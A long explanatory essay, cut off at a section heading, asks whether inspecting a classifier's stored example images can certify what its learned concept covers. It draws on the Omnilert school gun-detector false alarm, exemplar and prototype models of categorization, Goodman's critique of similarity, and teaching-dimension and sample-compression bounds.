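# Whether Inspecting Stored Exemplars Can Certify What a Learned Classifier Concept Means

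## The question and the argument behind it

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures under labels such as "handgun" or "sparrow". Modern classifiers learn to do this from large collections of labeled pictures rather than from written rules that a person could read and check. People who have to approve such a program therefore need another way to find out what it has learned, and an obvious one is to look at examples. Some classifiers sort a new picture by comparing it with stored pictures, which anyone can open to see whether they belong under the label.

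Suppose a school district wants to buy a gun detector, and an auditor inspects the twelve images stored for its "handgun" label. Twelve is a realistic number. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a classifier for 200 bird species and stored ten image parts for each. The auditor examines the twelve images carefully with a firearms instructor and finds that they all show handguns, with no toys, phones or cordless drills among them.

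The auditor can write that the twelve images are correct, but the school district wants to know what the detector will do with pictures nobody has seen yet. Matthews (2026) notes in *What is Omnilalert?* that the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connected one commercial gun detector to more than 7,000 cameras. How much, if anything, can the auditor infer about all that footage from twelve correct images?

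### Classifiers, concepts and examples

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe an image classifier as two functions applied in sequence, ŷ = g(f(x)). The function f turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its features, and g turns those numbers into a predicted label, ŷ. Each list of numbers is a point in a space, which researchers call the latent space, so any two pictures are some distance apart in it. A classifier with stored examples measures how much a picture resembles an example by how close the two are in this space.

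According to Medin and Rips in *Concepts and Categories*, cognitive scientists mostly agree that a concept is a mental representation that picks out a category. Philosophers agree less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) also describes two rival views, that concepts are abstract objects and that they are abilities. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A gun detector can at most tell guns from other things. "Learned concept" is still a useful name for whatever in a trained classifier does the sorting under one label, and using it does not imply that the program understands guns.

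The extension of a concept is the set of all things it applies to, seen and unseen. The extension of "handgun" includes pistols in museum cellars and pistols that a factory will make next year, so no collection of pictures could show all of it.

An exemplar is an individual example that a person or a classifier stores and compares with new cases. Two fields use the word "prototype" differently. In psychology, a prototype is a summary of what is typical of a category, and it need not match any example a person has met. In a prototype network, a neural network that classifies by comparison, a prototype is a learned reference point in latent space that people see as an image or a text. During training, Chen and colleagues move each prototype onto the nearest patch of a training photograph from the same class, so a psychologist would probably call the result an exemplar.

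### Examples in use and examples in an album

The twelve images on the auditor's screen could have come there in two quite different ways.

Stored exemplars could be part of the classifier's computation. The bird classifier computes features for a grid of patches in a photograph, measures how far each patch lies from every stored prototype, and converts short distances into high similarity scores. It keeps the highest score for each prototype and combines these scores into a weighted total for each species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a stored clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against the stored head of a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues stress that their explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". Deleting a prototype would change the totals and might change the species assigned to some birds.

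The images could instead have been selected after training. A researcher can run a large collection of pictures through a finished network and display the twelve that make a given internal unit respond most strongly. These pictures describe the unit, often vividly, but the network does not use them. It would sort every future picture the same way if the researcher deleted them.

Wan and colleagues apply the same distinction to the whole field. They call an explanation active when the designers build it into the model, and passive when someone adds it to an existing model. Passive methods work on almost any model, but their explanations arise separately from the prediction and may not reflect how the model reached it. The two sorts of image can look identical on a screen, so an auditor has to ask where the twelve images came from.

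### What the detector accepts and what people want it to accept

On October 20, 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County was eating Doritos while waiting with friends for a ride home. A gun detector made by Omnilert misclassified the scene as containing a gun and raised an alert. Matthews reports that, according to a lawsuit four students filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. School safety officials and a police representative looked at the images and canceled the alert within about two minutes. The principal then contacted the school's police officer about the original alert, and the complaint alleges that officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the students. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found weaknesses in the school's procedures. The Inspector General also found that the alert system's design could contribute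 to such mistakes, because someone who enlarges an image or watches the video on a phone may overlook the cancellation message.

Whether or not Omnilert's software stores examples, the case shows the difference between two sets that are easy to confuse. A classifier's acceptance set contains all the inputs it places under a label, including mistakes. The intended category contains what the people who build or audit the classifier want the label to cover. The image of the student with his snack was in the acceptance set for "gun" but not in the intended category.

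A classifier can also reject what it should accept. A student hurt in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert. The complaint alleges that the company's system was running and failed to detect the gunman's handgun. No court has established this, but if it is true, the image of that handgun was in the intended category and outside the acceptance set.

Describing an acceptance set is difficult, even for a single error. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (2026) reports that the system mistook a bag of chips for a firearm. The inspector general found, more specifically, that the alert came from a combination of the student's hand movements, the position of the object and the way it reflected light. "The detector accepts chip bags" would therefore be a poor description of the error, since the same bag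 lying on a bench might not have caused an alert.

The intended category also needs to be specified carefully. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed that evening, because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. That defense has some merit if the intended category is "scenes that a person should check", but the alert was plainly an error if the category is "firearms". Replica weapons, which Matthews says were involved in some of the Baltimore County alerts, raise the same difficulty. The choice of category doesn't change the acceptance set, but it does change which classifications count as mistakes, so an auditor has to settle on a category before checking the acceptance set against it.

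### Fixing and certifying

The question "Do the examples settle what the concept covers?" has two meanings, and much of the disagreement about stored examples seems to come from confusing them.

Something fixes a concept's extension if it determines which things the concept applies to, whether or not anyone can tell which things those are. Similarly, a large whole number determines its prime factors, even though for some numbers nobody knows what they are. If a finished classifier's settings stay the same, its stored examples and its method of comparing images with them determine whether it places each image it could receive under "handgun", although nobody has a list of the results.

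Examples certify a concept if they give an inspector enough evidence to assert, within a stated scope and error rate, that the acceptance set matches the intended category. The scope might be "footage from these cameras in daylight", and the error rate might be one missed gun in a thousand. Without such limits, the assertion would have to cover every picture anyone could take, and no inspector could responsibly sign it.

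Stored examples may well determine what a concept means without allowing someone who inspects them to certify that meaning, as the prime factors example suggests. Conversely, someone may have good reason to trust a detector's results without knowing what inside it produces them.

### Four views of concepts

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how human concepts work. Their theories are the most developed accounts of how an example can bear on a category, though a neural network need not resemble a human mind in this respect. The auditor's twelve images play a different role in each theory.

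On the classical view, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this definition as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under the concept. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to all unmarried men and nothing else. On this view, examples only illustrate a rule that could be stated without them.

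The prototype view replaces the definition with a summary of typical properties, and a thing belongs to the category if it has enough of them. Unlike definitions, this view explains the finding that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a plum and are quicker to agree that the apple is a fruit.

According to the exemplar view, people remember particular cases instead of a summary of the category. They put a new thing in the category whose remembered members it most resembles. Medin and Rips give the example of someone who sees an unfamiliar heron and counts it as a bird because it is like the flamingos and storks they already know, without comparing it to an average bird.

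The theory-theory holds that concepts depend on beliefs about causes, origins and functions, not only on resemblance. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a further reason for the view. People include wings, beaks and feathers in their concept of a bird but leave out eyes and feet, which birds have just as regularly. Knowing that wings make flight possible helps to explain this choice.

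The auditor's method fits the exemplar view best. If a concept consists of stored cases and a way of comparing things with them, then inspecting the cases reveals a large part of the concept, whereas on the classical view the cases would only illustrate it.

The views also differ on whether the conditions that fix what a concept refers to are also the ones people check when they sort things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the appeal of definitions is that the same conditions serve several purposes, including these two, so anyone who knows the definition also knows what fixes the concept's extension. Some later theories separate the two, so that a prototype explains quick sorting while something else, perhaps a causal connection to things in the world, settles what the concept is about. There is a parallel dispute over what a machine's detector refers to, which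 belongs with the properties that examples do not show.

### The argument for certification

An auditor who approves the gun detector because of twelve good images is relying on an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. The displayed examples are the ones the classifier uses.
2. Each of them looks right to the inspector.
3. What resembles them for the inspector also resembles them for the classifier.
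4. They cover the kinds of case that matter.
5. So the acceptance set matches the intended category.

People reason this way about real systems. For example, *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks in which users verify a concept such as "red" by inspecting the image parts that define it.

Suppose a camera records a pistol of a make that is not among the twelve examples. If the examples cover the kinds of case that matter, the pistol resembles at least one of them to the inspector. By premise 3 it also resembles that example to the classifier, and by premise 1 the classifier sorts by such resemblance, so it labels the pistol "handgun". Now suppose the camera records a bag of chips, which resembles none of the twelve to the inspector. To exclude it, the argument also needs premise 3 to hold in the other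 direction, so that whatever does not resemble the examples to the inspector does not resemble them to the classifier. Anyone who offers the argument presumably means both directions, so it is fairest to read premise 3 that way.

Each premise is at least plausible. Premise 1 is true by construction for a network like the bird classifier, which computes its answer from the scores against the stored prototypes. Premise 3 has some support from the way Chen and colleagues train that network. The training objective has one penalty for images with no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and another for patches that lie close to prototypes of other classes. Both are meant to produce a latent space in which patches that belong together are close together. The first penalty also gives some support to premise 4, because it pushes the prototypes to spread out until every training image has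 one nearby.

The auditor can settle only premise 2 by looking at the images. It holds for the gun detector, because a competent person checked all twelve images and found twelve handguns. The following sections take premise 2 as given and test premises 1, 3 and 4 and the inference to 5.

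## Why stored examples need a similarity rule

A cordless drill has a grip, a trigger and a short barrel, so its outline is much like a pistol's, though its color and material may be very different. Whether it resembles the twelve handguns stored under the detector's label depends on how much outline counts relative to other features, and the twelve images do not show how the detector weighs them. Under Premise 3 of the argument for certification, whatever resembles the examples for the inspector also resembles them for the classifier. The premise is therefore about how features are weighed as well as about the images.

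Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to explain human categorization by stored examples alone. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho describe the exemplar model as an extreme view, on which a person's concept is just the set of examples that person has met. But the standard mathematical exemplar models also need a similarity rule to turn stored examples into decisions about new cases. This rule consists of a distance measure, feature weights and sometimes a cutoff.

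### The context model

Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) turned the exemplar view into a theory that makes numerical predictions. To compare two items, the theory assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each dimension on which items can differ, such as color or size. If the items match on a dimension, the number is 1. If they differ, it is that dimension's similarity parameter, which is near 0 for an obvious difference and near 1 for one that people hardly notice. The similarity of the two items is the product of these numbers.

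Medin and Schaffer chose to multiply similarities across dimensions because a single difference can outweigh many matches. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody judges it to be one. If it matches a person on four dimensions, each counting as 1, and differs on a fifth, being alive, whose similarity parameter is 0.01, the product is 0.01, so the mannequin hardly counts as similar. Adding up the matches would instead give it a score of four out of five.

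In the theory, the probability that a person will answer "A" is the new item's total similarity to the stored examples of category A, divided by its total similarity to the stored examples of all categories.

One of their illustrations uses patterns with four two-valued dimensions. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new pattern is 0101, and every similarity parameter is 0.3. The new pattern differs from 0001 on one dimension (similarity 0.3), from 1111 on two (0.09) and from 1110 on three (0.027). These similarities add up to 0.417 for category A, and most of that comes from 0001, the closest example. The new pattern differs from each of the B patterns on two dimensions, which adds up to 0.27 for category B. Dividing 0.417 by the total of 0.687 gives 0.61, so people should call the pattern an A about 61 percent of the time.

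The parameters also represent attention. When someone attends to a dimension, its parameter falls, so differences on it matter more. A person who suspects that all the red cards belong in one pile may store very little about their shapes. So even in 1978, classification depended on these parameters as well as on the stored examples.

### Distance, similarity and choice

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which the handbook chapter *The generalized context model* (2012) dates to 1986, restates this idea in terms of distance. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, write the model in three steps. The first gives the distance between a new item i and a stored exemplar j:

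d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

Here xᵢₘ and xⱼₘ are the values of item i and exemplar j on dimension m, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference is ignored. The attention weight wₘ sets how much dimension m counts. The weights each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so giving more attention to one dimension leaves less for the others. The symbol Σₘ means the sum over all dimensions.

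Distance then becomes similarity:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

The expression exp(−z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −z. At distance 0 the similarity is 1, and it drops toward 0 as the distance grows. The sensitivity c, a positive number, sets how quickly it drops. Finally, the similarities give the probability that item i goes into category A:

P(A | i) = Σₐ s(i, a) / [Σₐ s(i, a) + Σ_b s(i, b)]

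In this last formula a runs over all the stored exemplars of category A, and b over those of category B.

Nosofsky's theory includes Medin and Schaffer's older theory as a special case. The exponential of a sum is the product of the separate exponentials, so for features that either match or differ by 1, exp(−c·wₘ) is exactly Medin and Schaffer's similarity parameter for dimension m. Nosofsky's theory also handles dimensions with graded values, such as length.

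A small example shows how much classification depends on the weights. Category A has one stored exemplar, a red square, and category B has one, a blue circle. The sensitivity is 4, and the new item is a red circle. It matches A's exemplar in color and B's in shape, and each mismatch counts as a difference of 1.

Suppose color has a weight of 0.9 and shape a weight of 0.1. The red circle differs from the red square only in shape, so the distance is 0.1 and the similarity is exp(−0.4), or about 0.670. It differs from the blue circle only in color, so that distance is 0.9 and the similarity is exp(−3.6), or about 0.027. The probability of A is 0.670 divided by 0.697, which is about 0.96. Other weights give other answers:

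| Weight on color | Weight on shape | Similarity to the red square (A) | Similarity to the blue circle (B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.670 | 0.027 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.670 | 0.04 |

Every row has the same two stored examples, a red square correctly labeled A and a blue circle correctly labeled B. An inspector could not tell from these examples whether the classifier will label a red circle A almost always or almost never.

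Sensitivity matters too. With the first row's weights but a sensitivity of 1, the probability of A falls from 0.96 to about 0.69.

The auditor has looked only at images filed under "handgun", but the choice formula also includes the other category's examples in its denominator. If a developer added a red circle to category B, the probability of assigning the red circle being classified to A would drop from 0.96 to about 0.39, even though A's exemplar and the weights were unchanged. If B had no exemplars, the formula would put everything in A with probability 1. For any classifier that decides by this kind of contrast, an inspector who sees only one category's examples is missing some of the stored examples that determine its decisions.

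### Weights that change with the task

The weights would be less of a problem if they were fixed, because an inspector could learn them once and reuse them. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky tested whether people's weights stay fixed. The 16 stimuli varied on dimensions that people can attend to separately. In an identification task, people had to tell the individual stimuli apart, and their confusion errors showed which ones looked alike to them. Nosofsky turned these errors into a map using multidimensional scaling, which places items closer together the more often people confuse them.

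The next test was whether the map could predict how people would sort the same 16 stimuli in four separate categorization tasks. Its predictions were accurate, but only on the assumption that attention changed the similarities from one task to the next. In effect, each task stretched the same map along the dimensions that mattered for that task and shrank it along the others. Two stimuli could therefore be close together in one task and far apart in another.

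The attention weights are inferred from model fitting, not observed directly, and a model with adjustable weights will fit more data than a model without them. The result is still fairly persuasive because the map came from a different task, so Nosofsky could not adjust the stimuli's positions on it to suit the categories.

Medin and Schaffer's data may show the same thing within a single experiment. They taught 32 people to sort nine schematic faces that differed in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. The best-fitting similarity parameter for eye height was 0.20 for the errors people made while learning and 0.00 for the test that followed. A value of 0.00 means that a difference in eye height alone made two faces count as completely dissimilar. The training faces had not changed. However, the two estimates come from different measures, ranked errors and response probabilities,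 so some of the shift may be due to the fitting.

### When an exemplar model behaves like a rule

If color has all the weight in the small classifier and shape has none, every red item is at distance 0 from the red square and 1 from the blue circle. A classifier that always chooses the more probable category then sorts red and blue items exactly as the written rule "red things are A, blue things are B" would. If it instead chooses at random according to the probabilities, it puts a red item in A about 98 percent of the time at a sensitivity of 4, and more than 99.99 percent of the time at a sensitivity of 10.

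Rules with several conditions work in much the same way. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, simulated an experiment in which an object counted as an A if it had an upside-down triangle on its sides, a cross at its center and a curly line on top. An exemplar model can reproduce this rule by weighting those three features equally, ignoring the rest, and accepting only items at distance 0 from a stored A. Brumby and Hahn likewise note that the part of their simulation that applies the rule is functionally equivalent to an exemplar model that attends only to the relevant features.

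People do not seem to ignore irrelevant similarity completely, even when they know the rule. In the experiments behind the simulation, Hahn and other researchers told participants the rule and showed them 12 objects that obeyed it, three times each. The participants then classified 96 new objects, half of which shared irrelevant features, such as body shape, with some of the 12 examples. They made errors on only 5 to 9 percent of the objects, so they were clearly using the rule, but they were faster to accept rule-following objects that also looked like the examples. This effect persisted when participants received feedback after each answer. Brumby and Hahn's simulation lost the effect with feedback because it learned to rely on the rule.

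An inspector cannot tell from stored examples alone even what general kind of classifier uses them. A program that compares whole images and one that checks a single feature, such as whether there is a dark object near a hand, could both store the same twelve images of handguns. All twelve would look right to the inspector in either case.

### Exemplars or prototypes

The prototype model is the main rival to these theories, and it might seem to escape the problem, because it compares a new case with one summary point per category and ignores the individual examples. Its distance formula is

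d(i, A) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − P_Aₘ|

where P_Aₘ is the value of category A's prototype on dimension m. The similarity is again exp(−c · d), and the probability of A is the similarity to A's prototype divided by the sum of the similarities to both prototypes.

The prototype model keeps the weights and the sensitivity. It would give the red circle the same probabilities as the exemplar model, since a category with one member is its own prototype. The two models can give different probabilities when categories have more members. In Medin and Schaffer's illustration, the prototype takes the most common value on each dimension, which is 1111 for A and 0000 for B. With equal weights, the new pattern 0101 is halfway between them, so the prototype model gives it a 50 percent chance of being an A, compared with 61 percent under the exemplar model.

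Medin and Schaffer tested the difference with a set of nine patterns that, according to Goldstone and colleagues, at least 30 studies have since used. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The pattern 1110 shares three features with A's prototype, 1111, while 1010 shares only two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 will be easier to learn. But 1110 differs by a single feature from two patterns in B and only one in A, whereas 1010 differs by a single feature from two patterns in A and none in B. Under the context model, if every similarity parameter is 0.3, 1010 has an 85 percent chance of being called an A and 1110 has a 71 percent chance.

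Thirty-two people learned the patterns as geometric figures. They averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, as the exemplar-based context model predicts. With faces instead of figures, the averages were 5.5 and 4.2, but that difference was statistically reliable only among the 14 participants who mastered the task. In the tests after learning, the context model had almost no advantage. For the geometric figures, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's responses, compared with 0.79 for the broad class of additive models that includes prototype theory.

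Almost fifty years later the question is still open. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, noticed that B's prototype is ambiguous in the original nine patterns, because B's members have a 0 and a 1 equally often on the second dimension. They fixed this by adding 1001 to B, and taught the ten patterns to 44 students as drawings of robots. Over the whole experiment, the exemplar model fit 26 students better and the prototype model fit the other 18 better. However, prototype use increased with practice, and quicker learners were more likely to use prototypes. The paper concludes that prototypes best characterized learning overall, which seems too strong given that the exemplar model fit more of the students.

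Brain imaging suggests that people may use both prototypes and stored exemplars. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) scanned people who were learning two "species" of cartoon animal with eight two-valued features. During learning, activity in some brain regions matched the prototype model's predictions, and activity in others matched the exemplar model's. By the final test, only the prototype signals remained, and the prototype model best described the answers of 66 percent of the participants. During learning, though, participants classified the animals they had studied more accurately than new ones equally far from the prototype (83 percent versus 77 percent), which a pure prototype model can't explain. The design also somewhat favored prototypes, because the training animals were all fairly close to them,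 which earlier work had shown to encourage abstraction.

Hutchinson and colleagues dispute a similar claim by Devraj and colleagues about a shift toward prototypes. Devraj's group taught people to sort nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "livamo". In one condition, each word appeared often at first and then more and more rarely. As the gaps grew longer, the exemplar model lost much of its advantage, and Devraj's group inferred that people were relying more on prototypes.

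Hutchinson and colleagues trace the change to two exceptional words, one in each category, that looked as if they belonged in the other. A prototype model always predicts that people will get such words wrong, so the exemplar model's advantage depends on how well people remember them. An exemplar model in which memories fade at the same rate in every condition reproduced the results without any shift in strategy, but a model that mixed exemplars with prototypes fit the data equally well. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the forgetting explanation because it is simpler and agrees better with earlier findings. Those are reasonable grounds, but they don't settle which explanation is correct.

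An auditor does not have to wait for the dispute between the rival models to be settled. The models differ on what people store, but both need weights and a sensitivity value before they can predict anything about a new case.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew a more radical conclusion from this dependence. In 1972 he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner set out his argument and answered it in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). They explain that Goodman thought similarity, like motion, needs a frame of reference. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players, and the word "similar" then adds no further information.

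Counting shared properties cannot by itself show that two things are similar, because any two things share as many properties as anyone cares to list. A handgun and a bag of chips both weigh less than a ton, less than two tons and less than three, and both fit in a backpack. They also differ in endless ways. Counting can give a definite answer only after something has settled which properties count. On Goodman's view, whatever settles that explains the sorting, and similarity does not.

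Medin and colleagues think that defining "similar" as "similar to the human eye" is too narrow, because people's judgments of similarity vary too much. A five-year-old asked why a cloud is like a sponge typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and release it later. Novices in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by underlying principles. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike after someone mentions pets. Three-year-olds who hear an object called a "wug" look for another wug of the same shape, but they pay more attention to size and texture if they hear only "Can you find another one?"

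Medin and colleagues argue that similarity can be flexible without being arbitrary, provided that it changes in systematic ways that psychologists can discover, so these findings need not support Goodman. They argue that the process of comparing two things supplies many of the respects in which they are similar, without anyone naming them in advance. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system lines up the parts that play the same role, the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, rather than running through a list of shared properties. Relations such as "revolves around" then count toward the similarity, while properties such as "hot" and "yellow" do not.

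This seems a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, at least when the charge is made against psychology. If the respects follow from the comparison in a regular way, a theory can describe how, and "similar" becomes a useful summary of that theory. But on this answer, the respects depend on who or what makes the comparison. The five-year-old and the adult compare the same cloud and sponge and find different things in common. A firearms instructor and an image classifier could differ at least as much when comparing a drill and a pistol. So the answer defends similarity but not premise 3, which needs evidence about the respects that the classifier itself uses.

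### Where examples and a known rule settle everything

For some classifiers, Goodman's demand is easy to meet because a programmer has specified the respects in which cases are compared. The simplest example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new case the label of the closest stored example.

Suppose such a program sorts leaves from two shrubs by length and width. It stores one leaf from shrub A, 2 centimeters long and 2 wide, and one from shrub B, 6 long and 4 wide. Its distance is the ordinary straight-line distance on a graph with length along one axis and width along the other. A leaf of length x and width y is closer to the A example if

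(x − 2)² + (y − 2)² < (x − 6)² + (y − 4)²

Multiplying out and canceling gives 2x + y < 11. This inequality describes every leaf the program would assign to A, including leaves that have not grown yet. Anyone can therefore measure a leaf and work out where it will go without running the program. For a leaf 5 centimeters long and 2 centimeters wide, 2x + y is 12, so it goes to B.

With more stored examples, the graph divides into cells, one around each example. Each cell contains all the points closer to its example than to any other. The acceptance set for A is the union of the cells around the A examples. However many examples there are, together with the distance they determine the label of every point except exact ties, for which the programmer has to add a convention.

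Knowing the distance rule includes knowing its units. If the program records length in centimeters and width in millimeters, the A example becomes (2, 20), the B example (6, 40) and the new leaf (5, 20). The new leaf is now 3 units from A's example and about 20 from B's, so the program classifies it as A. The leaves are the same as before, but changing the unit has multiplied the weight on width, just as swapping the weights did for the red circle.

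The labels also depend on whether the rule has a cutoff. With distances in centimeters again, the nearest-neighbor rule without a cutoff labels everything, so a postcard 15 centimeters long and 10 wide becomes a leaf from shrub B. If the programmer adds that nothing counts as a leaf unless it lies within 3 centimeters of a stored example, the program rejects the postcard. It also rejects a leaf 2 centimeters long and 6 wide, which it would otherwise have labeled A.

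An inspector who has the stored leaves, the units, the distance and the cutoff knows everything that determines the program's answers. The features are also ones a person can see and measure, unlike those a neural network computes for itself. The stored examples have a definite meaning here because the rule came with them. The inspector still has to measure more leaves to find out whether the line 2x + y = 11 also separates the leaves of the two shrubs, because that depends on the shrubs themselves.

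## When a finite set of examples determines a concept

Without the rule that came with the stored leaves, an inspector would have to infer it from the labeled examples, and a huge number of rules might fit them.

Suppose objects differ in four yes-or-no features: whether they have a grip, a trigger, a barrel and a metal surface. That allows 2⁴ = 16 kinds of object. A concept accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If an inspector learns the correct labels of ten kinds, 2⁶ = 64 concepts remain possible, because the concept could still accept or reject each of the other six. For each unlabeled kind, 32 of those concepts accept it and 32 reject it, so the inspector can't infer its label from the ten known ones. Even with fifteen labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the sixteenth kind.

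Examples can single out a concept only if something has already ruled out most of the candidates.

### Version spaces and teaching sets

The version space is the set of candidate concepts that agree with every example so far. *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Floyd and Warmuth, 1995) traces the term to work by Mitchell in 1977. Each new example can shrink the version space, and the examples determine the concept once only one candidate is left.

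Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many examples that takes when a helpful teacher chooses them. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labeled examples that fits that concept and no other candidate. (Goldman and Kearns call it a teaching sequence, but the order makes no difference.) The teaching dimension of a class of candidates C is

TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c)

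It is the number of examples a teacher needs for the concept in the class that is hardest to teach.

Suppose a student wants to know which whole-number scores from 0 to 100 earn a B on a test, and knows only that they form one unbroken range. There are 5,151 such ranges. The student then learns that scores of 30 and 60 both earned a B. The range could start at any of the 31 scores from 0 to 30 and end at any of the 41 scores from 60 to 100, so 31 × 41 = 1,271 ranges remain. If the student also learns that the near misses, 29 and 61, did not earn a B, only the range from 30 to 60 is left. More examples of B grades could not have narrowed it down this way, because seeing every score from 30 to 60 marked B would still leave all 1,271 ranges possible.

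The same method works in more dimensions. If the grade depends on a written score and an oral score, the candidates are rectangles on a grid, and with d scores they are d-dimensional boxes. Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, so any remaining candidate must contain the whole target box. For each of the 2d faces, the teacher also shows a negative example one step outside it, so no candidate can extend past that face. Some boxes need all of these examples, because a single positive example could be the entire box, and each negative example can block only one face. A ten-dimensional box needs 22 examples, although it may contain trillions of points.

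This depends on the grid. Gao, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) point out that no finite set of examples can identify a rectangle among all those with rational coordinates. If scores can be fractions, a range that excludes 29 might start at 29.5, and one that excludes 29.9 might start at 29.95. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so its boxes lie on a grid, but a teacher would have to find examples one rounding step outside each face.

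### What happens when exceptions are possible

The four examples also fail to determine the concept if the scores that earn a B might form two separate ranges. The student then has 1,651 candidates instead of one. Of these, 435 have a gap somewhere between 30 and 60, and another 1,215 include all of 30 to 60 plus a second range, such as 80 to 90. The last candidate is the original range.

Adding a few more examples hardly helps, because for every score there is a candidate that differs from the range 30 to 60 only at that score. One candidate leaves out only 45, for example, and another adds only 83. The teacher therefore has to show all 101 scores. Allowing a second range has raised the number of examples needed from 4 to 101, although the concept is still the range from 30 to 60.

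Goldman and Kearns describe a class in which one concept accepts every object and each of the others accepts all but one. To teach the concept that accepts everything, the teacher has to show every object, because each example rules out only one other concept. If that concept is removed from the class, one example is enough to teach any of the others.

A concept with two parts can be easier to teach than one with a single part. Suppose scores from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50 earn a B, and the student knows that there are at most two ranges. Eight examples at the edges are then enough to determine the concept, because any exception would require a third range. Goldman and Kearns make a related point about rules of the form "this and this, or that and that". A teacher can use examples to force a learner to add another alternative to the rule, but no example can stop the learner from adding more,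 so the learner has to know the limit already.

An auditor of a gun detector is much more like the student who must allow for exceptions than like the one who knows there is a single range. The Kenwood High School alert was one such exception, and no picture of a handgun would have ruled it out. A set of correct positive examples is always compatible with a classifier that accepts everything. Twelve good pictures of handguns can therefore exclude that classifier only alongside other information, such as examples from other categories or knowledge of how the detector works.

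### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

A teaching set has to work for any learner that chooses a concept that fits the examples. If the learner chooses by one known rule, fewer examples may be enough. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth built a theory on this idea in 1986, and Floyd and Warmuth developed it further.

A sample compression scheme has two parts. A compression function keeps at most k examples from a labeled set, and a reconstruction function uses them to build a classifier that must correctly label every example in the original set. For rectangles, the compression function keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points, and the reconstruction function draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. For test scores, the lowest and highest scores that earned a B are enough.

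In the test-score example, the rule "take the smallest range that contains the stored scores" picks out one of the 1,271 candidates left by the scores 30 and 60. The stored examples and the rule together determine the classifier, but they don't guarantee that it is correct, since a score of 29 may also earn a B.

The theory does, however, limit how often the classifier is likely to be wrong. Suppose someone draws m labeled examples independently from a fixed population, keeps k or fewer of them, and rebuilds a classifier that labels all m correctly. The probability that this happens with a classifier whose error rate on the population is greater than ε is at most

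Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(m, i) · (1 − ε)^(m − i)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. For any choice of i stored examples, the other m − i were not used to build the classifier, so they serve as a test. A classifier with an error rate above ε passes that test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m − i). Summing these probabilities over all possible choices gives the bound.

With 2,000 random students, two stored scores and an allowed error rate of 1 percent, the bound is about 0.004. This means the chance of getting a range that fits all 2,000 students but misgrades more than 1 percent of the population is at most about 0.4 percent. With 10,000 examples, 12 of them stored, and the same allowed error rate, the bound falls to about 0.00005.

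An auditor who looks only at the twelve stored images doesn't see the evidence for this bound, which comes from the thousands of examples that the classifier labeled correctly without storing them. The bound holds for any population, but only if future cases come from the same population as the sample. It limits the average error, so every mistake could fall on one unusual kind of case. It also assumes that the labels in the sample are right.

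Neural networks also tend to break the condition that the reconstruction rule must be fixed before anyone draws the examples. A prototype network learns its latent space from the same images that supply its prototypes, so the rule depends on the sample. Floyd and Warmuth describe an extended scheme that also stores b bits of extra information, which multiplies the bound by 2ᵇ. If a small network has a million learned weights of 32 bits each, and all of them count as extra information, then by this bound, keeping the error rate below 1 percent with twelve stored images would take about 2.2 billion training images. That is surely too pessimistic about how networks perform in practice, but it shows that most of the information in such a classifier could be in its weights rather than in the images the auditor sees.

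### Compression for every learnable class

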